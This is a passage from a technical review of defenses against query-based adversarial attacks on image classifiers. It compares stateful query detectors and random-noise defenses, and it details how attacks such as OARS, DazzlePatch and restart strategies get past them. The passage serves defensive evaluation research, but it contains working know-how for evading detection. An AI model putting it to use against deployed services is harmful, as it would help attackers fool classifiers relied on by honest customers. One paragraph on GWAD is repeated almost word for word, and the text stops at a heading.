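The simplest defense against OARS is to make the detector refuse more queries. In the first version of the paper, Feng and colleagues set Blacklight to refuse a query at about 15 matching hashes instead of more than 25. This stopped many of the retuned NES attacks on CIFAR-10. When they took the best of three nudge sizes for each image, the classifier still labelled 66.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 31% of ImageNet images.

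The earlier calculation suggests why. NES could use larger nudges, but its step was fixed at 0.01. A step of that size leaves about 18 hashes matching on CIFAR-10, enough for a refusal under the new rule, but only about 4 on ImageNet. When the attacker also adjusted the step and attacked the images that had survived, accuracy fell to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on ImageNet. The adapted Boundary Attack reduced it to 0% and 30%.

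A stricter threshold also raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% in the final version of the paper. At 300 million images a day, wrongful refusals would rise from about 600,000 to 2.7 million. To adapt, the attacker only has to rerun the search and use a larger spacing.

### Other hash settings and feature extractors

Coarser rounding also forces the attacker to spread queries further apart. Lee and colleagues rounded pixel values in steps of 80 instead of 50 and sometimes rounded up at random. With this change, the noise that OARS selected for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 roughly doubled, from at most 6.5 in either direction to at most 13.7. Neither of their two OARS attacks succeeded on any of the 20 ImageNet images. This is better evidence for the change than their CIFAR-10 result, because the CIFAR-10 attacks had already failed against ordinary Blacklight. But coarser rounding makes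 more legitimate images look alike, so they needed a second check, based on how the model's scores change over a series of queries, to filter out false alarms.

Feng and colleagues also replaced Blacklight's hashes with a neural encoder like the 2019 detector's, trained with newer methods. This didn't help much on CIFAR-10, where the adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to between 11% and 12%. On ImageNet, it resisted the attacks better than anything else they tried. Accuracy was 77.7% without an attack, 44% after the adapted NES attack and 55% after the adapted Boundary Attack. They concluded that neural encoders may work much better on large images. Papers on later detectors that use a neural encoder, or that compare whole series of queries, reported that these detectors resisted OARS.

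Three common perceptual hashes (aHash, pHash and a wavelet hash) did worse than Blacklight's own. With any of them in its place, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 5% under the adapted NES attack and 14% to 15% under the adapted Boundary Attack. At any threshold acceptable to honest customers, these hashes missed too many widely spaced queries.

### Two detectors at once

A provider could run Blacklight and PIHA together and refuse a query if either flags it. A query would then have to avoid matching earlier queries under two quite different kinds of hash. But the attacker sees only a single answer or refusal, so they can treat the pair as one detector. The table shows how OARS did on CIFAR-10 against Blacklight alone, in a larger test with 1,000 images, and against the pair. For comparison, the second column repeats the 2023 query counts against the per-account detector, where the attacker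 didn't have to disguise anything.

| Attack | Queries without disguise | Blacklight: success | Blacklight: queries | Both: success | Both: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 861 | 96% | 1,585 | 81% | 1,627 |
| Square Attack | 67 | 93% | 206 | 95% | 205 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,063 | 86% | 1,573 | 67% | 3,159 |
| QEBA | 948 | 97% | 1,324 | 91% | 2,078 |
| SurFree | 146 | 83% | 149 | 63% | 137 |
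| Boundary Attack | 680 | 99% | 2,819 | 89% | 2,821 |

The second detector lowered the success rate of five attacks, most of all for SurFree and HopSkipJump, but every attack still succeeded on more than 60% of images. It also adds false alarms to Blacklight's. Blacklight alone had roughly doubled the number of queries NES needed and quadrupled the number for the Boundary Attack, while SurFree needed hardly any more. Staying hidden therefore took some extra effort, but little compared with the three years that Li and colleagues had estimated for an attacker who waits for daily resets.

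### Hiding the refusal

An attacker using OARS must be able to tell which queries the detector has flagged, so a provider could return a random answer instead of a refusal. Feng and colleagues discussed this defense but didn't test it. Random answers are easy to recognise, however. If an attacker sends 20 slightly altered copies of a photograph that the model labels with confidence, nearly all of them should get the same label. With ten classes, a random label would be wrong nine times out of ten, so a mixture of labels shows that the copies were close enough together to be flagged. The attacker can then run the same binary search by counting unexpected labels instead of refusals. Random answers also harm honest customers, because someone whose picture sets off a false alarm gets a wrong answer without warning, which is worse than a refusal.

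*AdvQDet* also suggests a less harmful option, which is to repeat the stored answer to the earlier, similar query. This could still reveal the collision if the service returns exact scores, since two different images would hardly ever get identical scores by chance. If the service returns only labels, the collision would be harder to notice, because near-copies usually share a label anyway. Near the decision boundary, though, a batch of nudges should produce mixed labels. If all the labels are the same, the attacker has a reason to try a larger spacing.

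## Three newer detectors and the 2026 attack on them

OARS succeeds when it finds a spacing at which the detector lets queries through and the answers are still useful. Three detectors from 2024 and 2025 were designed to leave no such spacing, and their designers reported that OARS nearly always failed against them. AdvQDet detects copies of a picture even after fairly large changes. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) evaluates whole groups of related queries, and GWAD measures the angles between successive changes instead of their size. In June 2026, at a computer-vision conference in Denver, Ali and colleagues presented attacks that got past all three. Two of the detectors failed to stop versions of the Square Attack that use no techniques to avoid detection.

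### AdvQDet: a better encoder

AdvQDet keeps one store for all customers, as Blacklight does, but compares pictures with a neural encoder instead of hashes. The encoder comes from CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with captions, and turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers. AdvQDet compares two lists by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. It flags a query whose similarity to any stored one is above 0.90, or above 0.95 for small images such as those in CIFAR-10. It then returns the stored answer to the earlier query.

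CLIP's original encoder wasn't trained to resist attackers. AdvQDet's designers therefore trained 20 "prompt tokens", lists of numbers that enter the encoder together with the picture and change what it pays attention to. The training minimises

L(a, b) = −log [ exp(s(a, b) / τ) / Σ exp(s(a, k) / τ) ]

where a and b are two altered versions of one photograph, s is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant that sets how much small differences count, and the sum runs over the pictures in the training batch. The loss is low when a is much more similar to b than to any other picture. Half of the total loss comes from versions with ordinary changes. For the other half, the designers also added adversarial changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, so that the encoder would learn to match two versions of a picture even after an attacker had altered both.

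*AdvQDet* reports that none of seven attacks succeeded on five datasets at a budget of 0.05, and that the detector needed 2.66 queries on average to flag an attack. Most attacks begin by sending the unaltered photograph, so AdvQDet often caught the first altered copy. OARS versions of six attacks also failed on every image. When the designers gave the attacker full knowledge of the tuned encoder, the detector still flagged at least one of the first five queries, but they don't say how often this attacker eventually succeeded.

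Storing 100 queries for each of a million customers would take about 95 gigabytes. Comparing one query with a million stored ones took 2.6 milliseconds on a graphics card, so comparing it with all 100 million would take about a quarter of a second. The designers point to approximate search methods, which are faster.

### QPA: groups of related queries

QPA uses PIHA's perceptual hashes to find the earlier query most similar to each new one. It links the two if they are more alike than 90% of a set of benign images are to each other. Most benign images have no close match among the stored queries, so they stay unlinked. The queries in an attack form a tree, with a cluster of probes around one image, then a step to a new image and another cluster around that.

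Each link's weight is the share of hashes that its two queries have in common, and QPA adds up the weights in each connected group. Suppose an attacker uses OARS to keep the similarity at 0.4, below a detector's refusal threshold of 0.5. After 20 queries, the group has 19 links and a total weight of 7.6. Two photographs of the same building from honest users might have a similarity of 0.9, but they share only one link, so their total is also 0.9. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals, and a small neural network then checks those with more than 15 queries for the shape of an attack.

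According to *Query Provenance Analysis*, QPA flags an attack after about 20 queries on average and wrongly flags 0.04% of benign queries. It flagged 0.23% of frames from YouTube videos, while Blacklight flagged 31.68%. Blacklight's designers had measured a far lower rate for their detector on similar footage.

OARS still succeeded against QPA 4.08% of the time, averaged over six attacks and four datasets. It never succeeded on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 its versions of the Square Attack and QEBA succeeded 20% and 18% of the time. Both attacks fool the model on some images within ten queries, before QPA has a group large enough to analyze.

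QPA empties its store every 24 hours. Its designers calculate that an attacker who stops when refused and resumes after the reset would need 333 days, because the average attack takes 6,721 queries and can make about 20 a day. But that average includes some very slow attacks. The Square Attack needs 346 queries on ImageNet and can make about 18 a day, so it would finish in under three weeks.

### GWAD: the angle between changes

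In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) proposed GWAD, a detector that ignores how far apart the queries are. It subtracts each query from the next, then computes the cosine similarity of each pair of successive differences. This similarity depends only on the angle between the two differences.

GWAD is a detector that ignores how far apart the queries are. It subtracts each query from the next to get the change between them, then computes the cosine similarity of each pair of successive changes. This number depends only on the angle between the two changes.

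The supplement to *Mind the Gap* (2025) works out the value for HopSkipJump. To estimate a direction, that attack sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where the nudges u are random. The first change is u₂ − u₁ and the second is u₃ − u₂. Random nudges with thousands of entries are almost exactly at right angles to each other and almost equally long. If each has length r, both changes have length r√2, and the cosine is

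(u₂ − u₁) · (u₃ − u₂) / (r√2 × r√2) = −r² / 2r² = −0.5

NES sends its nudges in opposite pairs, x + u₁, x − u₁, x + u₂ and so on. The first two changes are −2u₁ and u₁ + u₂, and the cosine between them is −2r² / (2r × r√2), or about −0.71. In both cases r cancels out. Doubling the spacing doubles every change but leaves the angles the same, so the search for a safe spacing doesn't help against GWAD.

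Ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures also have an average cosine of about −0.49, because three unrelated pictures behave a little like three random nudges. But their values vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.39, while an attack's values cluster around one or two points. GWAD therefore makes a histogram of the last 256 values and passes it to a small neural network, which Park and colleagues trained on six attacks, not including the Square Attack.

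In the GWAD paper's tests, the detector caught at least 99.4% of attack sequences. Its false-alarm rate was 0% on CIFAR-10, 0.03% on ImageNet and 18% on successive film frames, where Blacklight's was 25%. The OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD, and the OARS version of the Square Attack succeeded 5% of the time.

An attacker can disturb the histogram by sending unrelated pictures between the attack queries. Detection stayed perfect with up to 1.5 unrelated pictures per attack query, fell to about 80% with two, and was close to zero with ten. Park and colleagues added a filter that compares the outlines in each picture with those in the last 100 queries and passes on only pictures with similar outlines. This restored detection to over 99% with ten unrelated pictures per attack query.

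If GWAD watched a service's combined traffic, other customers' pictures would have the same effect as the attacker's fillers. The filter might not work for a large service, because Park and colleagues tested it with at most 1,000 stored queries, and a service that receives 300 million images a day gets that many in 0.3 seconds. If GWAD watched each account separately instead, an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts.

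### Why OARS learns nothing

The binary search in OARS needs some queries to pass and others to fail. If the detector refuses every batch, the attacker learns only to try a larger spacing, and keeps increasing it until the images are too distorted for the model's answers to be useful. Resampling doesn't help, because the replacement queries fail too.

Ali and colleagues ran the OARS version of the Square Attack against AdvQDet on 200 ImageNet images, with 700 queries each. The detector flagged 99.57% of the queries, all but three per image. OARS used those three to set the number of squares to draw, and it never succeeded, even after four fresh starts. It succeeded against QPA on 4% of images, and on 7% after four fresh starts.

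Park and colleagues saw the same lack of feedback with GWAD. As they increased the size of the nudges in the OARS version of NES, Blacklight's detection rate fell from 99.2% to zero, while GWAD's stayed at 100%. These results don't show that the detectors would stop an attacker who changed something other than the spacing.

### The Square Attack under another distance measure

GWAD's designers tested it against attacks limited by ℓ2 distance. Ali and colleagues used the standard ℓ∞ version of the Square Attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 8,000 queries per image. They filled GWAD's history before the attack so that it could detect from the start. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01, the attack succeeded on 63.8% of images, and GWAD flagged 8.7% of the queries. Raising the limit to 0.05 increased the success rate to 99.8%, and GWAD flagged 0.7% of the queries.

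At 0.01, all but one of the 638 successful images also met GWAD's own ℓ2 limit, so a looser limit doesn't explain the result. The pattern of changes probably matters more. The squares overlap and alter different numbers of pixel values, so the angles between changes should vary more than those between small random changes, as they do for images that aren't part of an attack. GWAD better detected a version that draws several squares at once. OARS also draws several, so its disguise may have made the attack easier to detect. Shortening GWAD's history to 16 values raised the share of flagged queries to about 40%, but the attack still succeeded on 59% of images at 0.01 and 99.5% at 0.05.

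In QPA's original tests, only the NES attack used an ℓ∞ budget. Ali and colleagues found that the Square Attack succeeded against QPA on 1% of ImageNet images with ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1, but on 32.5% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. If the ℓ2 budgets are ordinary straight-line distances, this comparison exaggerates the effect of the distance measure, because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows an ImageNet image to change by up to about 19 in ℓ2 distance. Still, 0.05 is a standard budget, and a third of the images is a high success rate for an attack that isn't designed to evade detection. QPA flagged 98% of the queries, so the attack often succeeded using only the few that QPA answered.

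### Random restarts

A random restart is a new attempt on the same image with different random choices. Against a stateful detector, an attacker can stop when detected, wait for the next reset of the store and start again. Unlike an attacker who resumes a long attack after each reset, this one needs a single run that happens to succeed before detection.

Ali and colleagues counted successes cumulatively across runs, retrying only the images on which earlier runs had failed. They raised the budget when progress stalled. The table shows their results against QPA on 200 ImageNet images, using their new attack, DazzlePatch, and a version of the Square Attack that draws 150 squares per query. Each run had up to 700 queries.

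| Runs so far | Largest budget so far | Square Attack: success | Square Attack: queries flagged | DazzlePatch: success | DazzlePatch: queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 59.5% | 17.2% | 34.5% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 20.1% | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 88.0% | 15.4% | 77.0% | 2.9% |
| 15 | 0.09 | 96.0% | 10.7% | 87.5% | 2.6% |

With QPA's daily reset, 14 restarts would take two weeks. The Square Attack succeeded more often, but DazzlePatch set off fewer alarms, about 18 in a full first run compared with about 120 for the Square Attack. That difference would matter if the provider closed the attacker's account after each alarm.

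### DazzlePatch: a new background for every query

DazzlePatch exploits the fact that the perturbation budget applies only to the finished image, so the queries along the way can look like anything. The attacker cuts out the centre of the original photograph, which is a little over half of its area, and places it inside a different photograph for each query. A standard query attack, here the Square Attack with many squares, alters only the centre. At the end, the attacker puts the altered centre back inside the original border, so the finished image is within the budget.

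The approach resembles the query blinding of 2019. Its weak point is the last step, because a centre that fools the model against other backgrounds may not fool it against its own background. The attack therefore continues after the first misclassification to make the model more confident in the wrong answer. In one run against AdvQDet, removing this extra phase reduced the success rate from 21% to 13.5%.

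The attack needs real pictures as backgrounds. When Ali and colleagues filled the border with random noise, AdvQDet still flagged 99.57% of the queries, and only 5% of the attacks succeeded. When they used photographs of snowmobiles and snowploughs, it flagged about 41%. CLIP's training may explain the difference, since the encoder responds to what a picture shows, and a new scene around the centre changes that more than noise does.

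The next table gives the cumulative results against AdvQDet. In the last column, the provider also cropped each incoming picture at random.

| Runs so far | Largest budget so far | Square Attack | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 23.0% | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
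| 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

At the perturbation budget that AdvQDet's designers used, DazzlePatch succeeded on 21% of images in one run and on 39% after nine restarts. Reaching 75.5% took 21 restarts and a budget of up to 0.09. That rate combines 78 images on which the attack succeeded with a budget of 0.05, 30 more at 0.07, and another 43 at 0.09.

The Square Attack column shows how much of this success required no evasion. AdvQDet flagged 99.71% of that attack's queries, all but two per run, so the attacker was in effect trying a couple of random patterns and waiting for the next reset. After 22 runs, this had worked on almost half of the images. Ali and colleagues blame the classifier when an ordinary Square Attack image fools it on the first query, since no detector of repeated queries could have stopped that image. The gap between the two columns, 7 percentage points after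 one run and 26.5 after 22, is a better measure of DazzlePatch's contribution.

Random cropping makes DazzlePatch easier to detect because it often removes part of the substituted background. Cropping cut the attack's final success rate from 75.5% to 49%. But a stronger version of the attack, with 5,000 queries and a smaller centre, raised the success rate against the cropped system from 11% to 17% in a single run at 0.05. Ali and colleagues don't report how cropping affected the classifier's accuracy or the number of false alarms.

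All these attacks used the model's scores. Ali and colleagues suggest that a hard-label attack could alter the centre instead, but they haven't tested this.

### False alarms on traffic signs

*AdvQDet* gives no false positive rate. Hooda and colleagues had argued that better detection generally costs more false alarms, so this was an important omission for a detector that flags most attacks by the third query. Ali and colleagues measured how often AdvQDet matched a German traffic sign with a sign of a different class:

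| Sign | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Bump ahead | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.1% | 6.7% |
| Pedestrians | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |

AdvQDet's designers chose the threshold of 0.95 for these images, so the last column is the fair one to judge it by. Even at that threshold, AdvQDet flagged nearly three quarters of the signs showing a speed limit of 80. When it flags a picture, it returns the answer for the earlier picture it matched, so a customer who sends a sign for 80 could get the answer for a different limit without any warning.

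Ali and colleagues found similar problems on other datasets at a threshold of 0.90. On ImageNet, where AdvQDet's designers had also used 0.90, it flagged 58% of pictures of great white sharks and 6% of pictures of lemons. These are rates for selected classes of 50 pictures each, not an average for the dataset. On a collection of skin photographs, AdvQDet matched 97.5% of pictures of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, with pictures from non-cancerous classes. Ali and colleagues think retraining the prompt tokens on such images might help.

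### A checklist for testing detectors

None of the three original papers had tested random restarts, and each had left out something else that turned out to matter. Ali and colleagues recommend that anyone who evaluates a stateful detector should:

- measure how often it flags honest queries;
- test it with ℓ∞ budgets as well as ℓ2 ones;
- test it with random restarts, to see whether it can afford to empty its store;
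- try several realistic perturbation budgets;
- attack it with a method designed to get around that detector.

The last item is the hardest to satisfy, because a failed attempt may only mean that the tester didn't find the right method. OARS was the right method for Blacklight and PIHA. The later papers reused it against detectors that work differently, and the ordinary Square Attack turned out to be a stronger test of those. The list also omits label-only attacks, although a detector's results may depend on what the service returns.

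### Correlated scores

Also in June 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed a detector that adds information from the model's answers. A surveillance camera and an attacker may both send long runs of similar pictures. But an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers and tries to push the score in one direction, so successive scores should be related. The researchers expect scores for legitimate pictures to vary without a trend.

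The first phase is the modified version of Blacklight's comparison described in the previous section. It deliberately flags too many queries and groups similar ones into sequences. When a sequence reaches 15 queries, the second phase takes the class the model predicted for the first picture and lists that class's score for every picture in the sequence. It then applies the Ljung–Box test to these scores, a standard test of whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones.

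Take six scores that fall steadily: 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70. The correlation of each score with the next, as the test calculates it, is 0.5. In the order 0.78, 0.86, 0.90, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.82, the same scores have a correlation of about −0.01. For n scores, if the test looks only at neighbours, it computes

Q = n(n + 2) × ρ² / (n − 1)

where ρ is that correlation. The falling series gives Q = 2.4, a value that unrelated scores would reach about 12% of the time. A steady fall over 15 scores gives ρ = 0.8 and Q = 11.7, which would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time. This is why the detector waits for 15 queries. Lee and colleagues flag a sequence if the probability is below 2.5%.

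They hid the first 50 queries of each of 20 attacks among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills, and repeated this for five kinds of attack. The averages were:

| Dataset | Detector | Attack queries detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight | 97% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-phase detector | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight | 91% | 42% |
| ImageNet | Two-phase detector | 100% | 6% |

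On ImageNet, the new detector's false positive rate reached 9% in the test with the Boundary Attack. This is high compared with the 0.1% that earlier designers aimed for, but more than a quarter of the honest pictures were camera stills. In the test on whole sequences, where Blacklight had flagged nearly all the camera stills, the new detector flagged none of the 100 camera sequences and all 100 attacks on each dataset. That is encouraging, though a camera watching an object slowly approach could also produce a steady trend in the scores.

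The detector needed about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Many runs of DPAttack, the label-only attack from January 2026, would finish before then. But the provider can use this detector even if customers see only labels, because it still has the scores.

Lee and colleagues didn't test the detector against any attack newer than OARS, and they ran OARS only against the first phase. Nobody has therefore shown how well the score test works against an attacker who tries to defeat it, for example by mixing in similar pictures whose scores follow no trend. Lee and colleagues compared the detector only with Blacklight, so the results don't show whether it is better than AdvQDet, GWAD or QPA.

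DazzlePatch would be an informative test of Lee and colleagues' detector. They designed its similarity measure partly for an attacker who keeps the important part of a picture and varies the background, so the first phase might detect the repeated centre. But the changing backgrounds would also make the scores jump between queries, which could hide the trend that the second phase is meant to find.

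## Adding random noise to each query

A provider can also disrupt an attack without storing past queries by adding a little random noise to every image before the model processes it. If an attacker sends two nearly identical images and gets different scores, the difference may come from the attacker's change or from the noise.

The service adds a normally distributed random number to each pixel value and draws new numbers for every query, so the same image sent twice gets two slightly different sets of scores. The standard deviation of the noise, ν, is typically 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 2.5 or 5 brightness steps out of 255. The defense takes one line of code and no retraining. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) named it Small Noise Defense in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, and Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied the same method under the name Random Noise Defense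 in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

Adding noise relies on attackers sending more images near the model's decision boundary than honest users do. With ν = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues found that noise changed the label of 2.1% of ordinary test images, but about 25% of the images sent during four hard-label attacks.

### Noise in a gradient estimate

To estimate a gradient, an attacker compares the margin at an image x with the margin at x + μu, where u is a random direction and μ is the size of the probing step (σ in the earlier formula for NES). With the defense in place, the service adds its own noise, νv₁ to one image and νv₂ to the other. The estimate becomes

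g = [M(x + μu + νv₁) − M(x + νv₂)] / μ × u

Over short distances, the margin changes roughly in a straight line. Let s(w) be the rate at which it changes in direction w. The part of the formula before the final u is then approximately

s(u) + (ν / μ) × [s(v₁) − s(v₂)]

The first term is the signal the attacker wants, and the second is noise. Since u, v₁ and v₂ come from the same distribution, the slopes along them are typically the same size, and the difference between two independent slopes is typically √2 times as large. The noise is therefore √2 × ν/μ times the size of the signal. If the defender uses ν = 0.02, this ratio is 28 for NES with its original step of 0.001 and 1.4 with a step of 0.02.

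Qin and colleagues also concluded, under weaker assumptions, that the protection depends on ν/μ, the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probing step. They proved that the expected number of queries for such an attack is at most a constant times (ν/μ + √2/2)². This limit is about 6 times higher at a ratio of 1, and 860 times higher at a ratio of 20, than at a ratio near 0. But it is an upper limit, so an attack may need far fewer queries. Fu and colleagues object that a defender needs a lower limit, which this analysis doesn't provide.

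Noise harms random search when it reverses a comparison. In the two-pixel example from the first section, two probes had margins of 0.135 and 0.105. Noise with ν = 0.02 gives each margin a random error of about 0.045, so the attacker would see them in the wrong order 32% of the time. The Square Attack is less vulnerable to noise than NES because it changes whole patches by as much as the perturbation budget allows, which usually changes the margin more.

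### Larger steps and repeated queries

An attacker who knows about the noise can average it out by sending each image many times. Suppose two images have scores that differ by 0.001, and each answer carries a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. After n queries per image, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.01 × √(2/n). To bring this down to 0.0005, half the true difference, the attacker needs

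n = 2 × (0.01 / 0.0005)² = 800

The comparison then takes 1,600 queries, instead of two without noise. The error can also be larger than 0.01. Byun and colleagues measured an average error of 0.04 in the margin on CIFAR-10 with ν = 0.01, which would raise the number of repeats from 800 to 12,800.

Larger steps require far fewer queries. If the attacker makes the step ten times as large, the scores differ by about 0.01 and a standard error of 0.005 is enough, which takes 8 repeats per image instead of 800. When Qin and colleagues used a step of 0.01 against noise of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, NES hardly ever failed. But scores taken farther from the image are less informative about the slope at the image itself. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

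Repeating an exact query also helps NES less than probing a new direction. The attack already averages over random directions, which cancels the defender's noise too.

Byun and colleagues argue that averaging has a deeper flaw, because the average score of many noisy copies of an image isn't the score of the original image. Their example is a function that adds up the squares of the pixel values. For a black image of 224 by 224 pixels, the true value is 0, but with ν = 0.01 the average is about 15. However, the error in this example is the same for every image, so it cancels when an attacker compares two of them. More generally, the attacker has to fool the service with the noise included, and the averages describe how the service behaves with that noise.

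### Results against ordinary and adaptive attacks

The defense looked very strong against attacks that were not designed to handle noise. Byun and colleagues ran six attacks on an ImageNet model with up to 20,000 queries each. Noise of 0.01 cut the attacks' average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%, and HopSkipJump's from 99.6% to 8.4%. The model's accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%.

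They also tried an adaptive version of HopSkipJump that sends every query several times and uses the most common label. On CIFAR-10, with 20 copies of each query and 200,000 queries in total, it succeeded on 46.6% of images, compared with 31.0% for the ordinary attack with the same total. With only 10,000 queries in total, sending five copies of each lowered the success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%. When there was no noise, the ordinary attack succeeded on 89.2% of images with 10,000 queries.

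Qin and colleagues tested whether averaging repeated queries helps an attacker overcome noise of 0.02. On ImageNet, NES with a step of 0.001 failed on 76.2% of images. Repeating each query ten times lowered the failure rate to 69.1% when the attacker also got ten times as many queries, but raised it to 78.1% when the total stayed at 10,000. In a later comparison, they tuned both the step size and the number of repeats, and NES failed on 24.5%. The models may have differed, but the size of the drop suggests that larger steps helped NES much more than averaging did.

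Three groups have tested noise of 0.02 against the Square Attack on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 0.05. One of these tests comes from Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, who used the noise defense as a comparison for their own method of altering scores. The last two columns give the share of images on which the attack failed:

| Test | Model | Query limit | Changes to the attack | Without noise | With noise |
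|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-50 | 2,500 | none | 1.6% | 53.3% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | none | 0% | 25% |
| Qin and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | tuned square size and repeats | 0% | 10% |

The models differ, but the pattern is what we would expect if noise mainly slows the attack. Fu and colleagues (February 2026) also tried three adaptive tactics, such as sometimes accepting a worse candidate, and none reduced accuracy below 53.1%. But they designed these tactics for defenses that distort scores and didn't include averaging or larger steps, so 53.3% probably overstates how well the noise defense works.

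The benefit of averaging is less clear for the Square Attack. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.01, Dashtbani and colleagues ran the attack for up to 1,000 rounds. It succeeded on 56.8% of images with one query per candidate, 77.4% with five and 82.7% with ten. But the ten-query version could use 10,000 queries, while the one-query version could use only 1,000. In another of their tests, with a different sample of images, the ordinary attack succeeded on 89.8% with 10,000 queries, so running it for longer might have worked just as well as averaging. When Qin and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 queries, however, averaging over ten repeats cut the attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%.

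### The cost in accuracy

Because the noise goes into the image, it can change the label as well as the scores. Fu and colleagues tested images that the model had originally classified correctly, and noise of 0.02 alone reduced its accuracy on them to 95.8%. Qin and colleagues measured a drop from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. A customer who uploads the same borderline picture twice may also get two different labels.

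A provider can reduce this loss of accuracy by training the model a little further on noisy images. After this training, Qin and colleagues' ImageNet model was 71.2% accurate with noise of 0.05. The tuned NES attack's failure rate rose from 24.5% to 42.1%, but the tuned Square Attack's rose only from 10.1% to 14.6%. Noise helped more on a model already trained on adversarial examples, where it raised the Square Attack's failure rate from 15.9% to 38.6%. However, that model classified only 58.2% of ordinary images correctly.

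Noise also does little against an attacker who gets search directions from a source other than the target model. Byun and colleagues tested it against the Subspace Attack, a hybrid method that uses gradients from substitute models to decide where to probe. Noise alone didn't stop the attack effectively, but noise combined with adversarial training cut its success rate from 100% to 42.4%.

### Boundary searches with wrong labels

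Noise affects label-only attacks differently. HopSkipJump's binary search relies on every label being correct, so one early mistake can ruin it. In the earlier two-pixel search, the second query, a quarter of the way along the line, should return "cat", but with noise of 0.02 it returns "dog" about 16% of the time. The attacker then searches only the first quarter of the line, where nearly every further answer is "cat", and ends up close to the 25% mark. The image there is still a cat, some way from the true boundary at 40%, so the attacker learns little about direction from the nudges around it.

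*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) showed that a little noise can make HopSkipJump much less effective. Replacing a random 5% of the labels from a model that reads handwritten digits left the attack's final images almost four times as far from the originals, at a median distance of 0.022 instead of 0.006 (scaled for image size). When 10% of the labels were random, the distance was 0.036. Sending each query three times and taking a vote brought it down to 0.013.

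Their own attack, PopSkipJump, stayed at 0.006 in all these tests. It makes three changes to HopSkipJump:

- The boundary search allows for errors. The attacker assumes that the probability of each label changes along the line in an S-shaped curve, and keeps an estimate of where the middle of the curve is, how steep it is and how often labels are wrong. Each query goes to the point where the answer should improve this estimate most.
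- The nudges are much larger, by a factor of about 1,700 on CIFAR-10, so that more of them land clearly on one side of the boundary. Without noise, this made little difference to HopSkipJump's results.
- The number of nudges depends on the estimated noise. If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, the useful part of HopSkipJump's average shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many nudges. With a quarter of the labels wrong, that is four times as many.

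Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump against several randomized defenses, including Gaussian noise and random cropping. After the same number of rounds, its adversarial images were about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump produced on the undefended model. They concluded that these defenses add almost no robustness against hard-label attacks. But the rounds had no fixed query limit, and at high noise levels an attack could take a million queries, so noise can still protect a service where attackers can't make that many.

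### Noise only for uncertain images

The model classifies most legitimate users' images with high confidence, but an attacker searching for the decision boundary has to query images it classifies with low confidence. At the boundary, two classes tie for the highest score, so neither can score above 0.5. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed, in *Closing the Gap*, adding noise only when the model's highest score on the original image is below a threshold τ. In that case, the service runs the model again on a noisy copy. Otherwise, it returns the first answer.

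One test of this defense used the PopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10, with noise of 0.05 and a limit of 20,000 queries. Without noise, the model classified 95% of ordinary images correctly.

| Threshold τ | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 1 (noise on every query) | 82% | 71% |

A threshold of 0.8 restores nearly all the lost accuracy but reduces protection by 12 points. With lower thresholds, accuracy under attack fell as low as 43%. These attacks used only 100 images, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. With noise of 0.02 on every query, the level that hardly reduces accuracy on ordinary images, only 53% of images were still classified correctly after the attack.

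On ImageNet, selective noise improved accuracy under attack by at most one percentage point. This is weak evidence about whether selective noise works, because PopSkipJump succeeded on only 3% of the images even without a defense, which left almost no room for improvement.

Zimmer and colleagues consider their method best suited to services that return only labels, and they tested it only against hard-label attacks. If the service returns scores, an attacker who starts from a confidently classified picture gets exact scores until the highest one drops below τ, and can use them to make much of the progress toward an adversarial example.

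### PredCoin

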